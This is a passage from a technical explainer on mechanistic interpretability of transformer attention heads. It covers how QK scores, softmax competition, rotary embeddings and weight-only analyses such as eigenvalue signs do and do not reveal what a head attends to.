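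The first term uses a QK matrix that doesn't depend on the distance between tokens. Its rank can't exceed the size of the head's content key or of the compressed vector, and all the heads together can read only what W_D keeps. The second term can add rank up to the number of rotated dimensions. Token tables, singular directions and feature pairs all apply directly to the first term, so this design is easier to interpret than ordinary rotary attention. The second term depends on content as well as position, because both residual vectors appear in it. *QK-Normed MLA* (2026) adds QK-Norm to the content term. The learned gains then mainly determine how large that term can get, and the complication with key lengths returns.

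DeepSeek's newer models depart further from the textbook formula. In DeepSeek-V4, a query can score either a single earlier token or a compressed block that stands for several. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a 40-layer model with sliding-window attention, which is limited to recent tokens, in the first two layers and a compressed, sparse form of attention in the rest. If a block containing "dogs near the" gets a high score, we can't tell from the score which word was responsible. The QK matrix still acts on vectors, but a vector can now represent several tokens, and then a rule of the form "this token attends to that one" is not well defined.

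### The same score can win or lose

Suppose all of this is under control and a reader can compute every score exactly. The attention weight still depends on the competition. In "the dogs near the cat bark", the plural verb gave "dogs" a score of 8 and "cat" a score of 4. Now put the same words in a longer text where some earlier token scores 11:

| | "dogs" | "cat" | Rival token |
|---|---|---|---|
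| Score | 8 | 4 | 11 |
| Weight without the rival | 0.98 | 0.02 | – |
| Weight with the rival | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.95 |

The score of 8 gets most of the attention in one text and very little in the other. The ratio of the weight on "dogs" to the weight on "cat" is about 55 to 1 in both, because it depends only on the difference between their scores. That difference depends only on the query and those two keys, whereas each weight depends on every score in the row. A claim such as "the head prefers plural nouns to singular ones" can therefore hold across texts when "the head attends to plural nouns" does not.

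The competition also determines how much a given term affects the pattern. As a token's score rises, its attention weight A changes at a rate of A(1 − A), which is largest when A is 0.5 and close to zero when A is near 0 or 1. If a feature pair adds 1 to a token's score, a weight of 0.5 becomes 0.73, but a weight of 0.98 only becomes 0.99. Two feature pairs with equal attributions can therefore have very different effects on the pattern.

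ACC++ accounts for this when tracing causes on the key side by including what earlier components wrote at all the competing tokens, even those that end up with little attention.

With rotary embeddings, the difference between two scores takes a slightly different form. If j is at distance τ and m is at distance τ′, then, leaving out the scale factor,

score(i,j) − score(i,m) = x_i^T W_Q^T (R_τ W_K x_j − R_τ′ W_K x_m)

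Even if the two residual vectors are identical, the difference usually isn't zero, so distance alone can decide between two copies of a word.

One can also ask which keys a head treats as interchangeable. Comparing them by cosine is tempting but unsafe, because a stretch M that leaves every score unchanged can change the cosine between two keys. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) offers a measure without this defect for models that don't use rotary embeddings:

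d(k_1, k_2)² = (k_1 − k_2)^T W_Q Σ W_Q^T (k_1 − k_2)

Here Σ is the average of x x^T over the residual vectors at query positions. The result is the average squared change in the score when one key replaces the other. Two very different keys still count as the same if swapping them doesn't change the score for any query that occurs in practice. Finding Σ requires running the model on text.

### What the weights show without any text

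Without running the model, a researcher can find which subspaces a head reads on the query and key sides, which heads share a key side, how the pairing changes with distance, and how strongly the head's weights use fast or slow pairs. For a previous-token head that ignores content, this may be nearly the whole explanation. For heads that match content, the weights show possible preferences, and the researcher has to run the model on real text to find out which of them ever affect attention.

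Some patterns in the weights also look meaningful but follow from the algebra alone. Any QK matrix is the sum of a symmetric part and an antisymmetric part, and a vector's score with itself depends only on the symmetric part. An earlier researcher found that 33 of the 64 largest eigenvalues of the symmetric part were negative in one GPT-2 head, and suspected that this made the head suppress itself. O'Desky checked 9,512 heads in 14 models and found that exactly half of the symmetric part's nonzero eigenvalues were negative in every head. He proved that this follows from building the matrix out of W_Q and W_K, provided the rows of the two matrices are all linearly independent. The first toy head, for example, has symmetric-part eigenvalues of 3 and −3 but doesn't suppress anything.

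Counting the signs of the symmetric part's eigenvalues is therefore uninformative, though the relative sizes of the positive and negative eigenvalues vary between heads. The result doesn't apply to the eigenvalues of the full QK matrix, which Kamath and colleagues used for their concordance heads. O'Desky also reports that trained QK matrices generally have a large effective rank, so there is little reason to expect a few directions to summarize them.

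The sign of an interaction between weight parts is also hard to determine from the weights alone. Bushnaq and colleagues wanted to use only the weights to measure how strongly a query part and a key part interact at each distance. The weights gave the size of the interaction but not whether it usually raises or lowers the score, which depends on whether each part's typical reading is positive or negative. They had to take those two signs from the model's activations on real text. Similarly, a purely weight-based analysis of "verb" and "noun" could show that the two directions interact strongly at short distances, but not whether the interaction makes verbs attend more or less to nouns.
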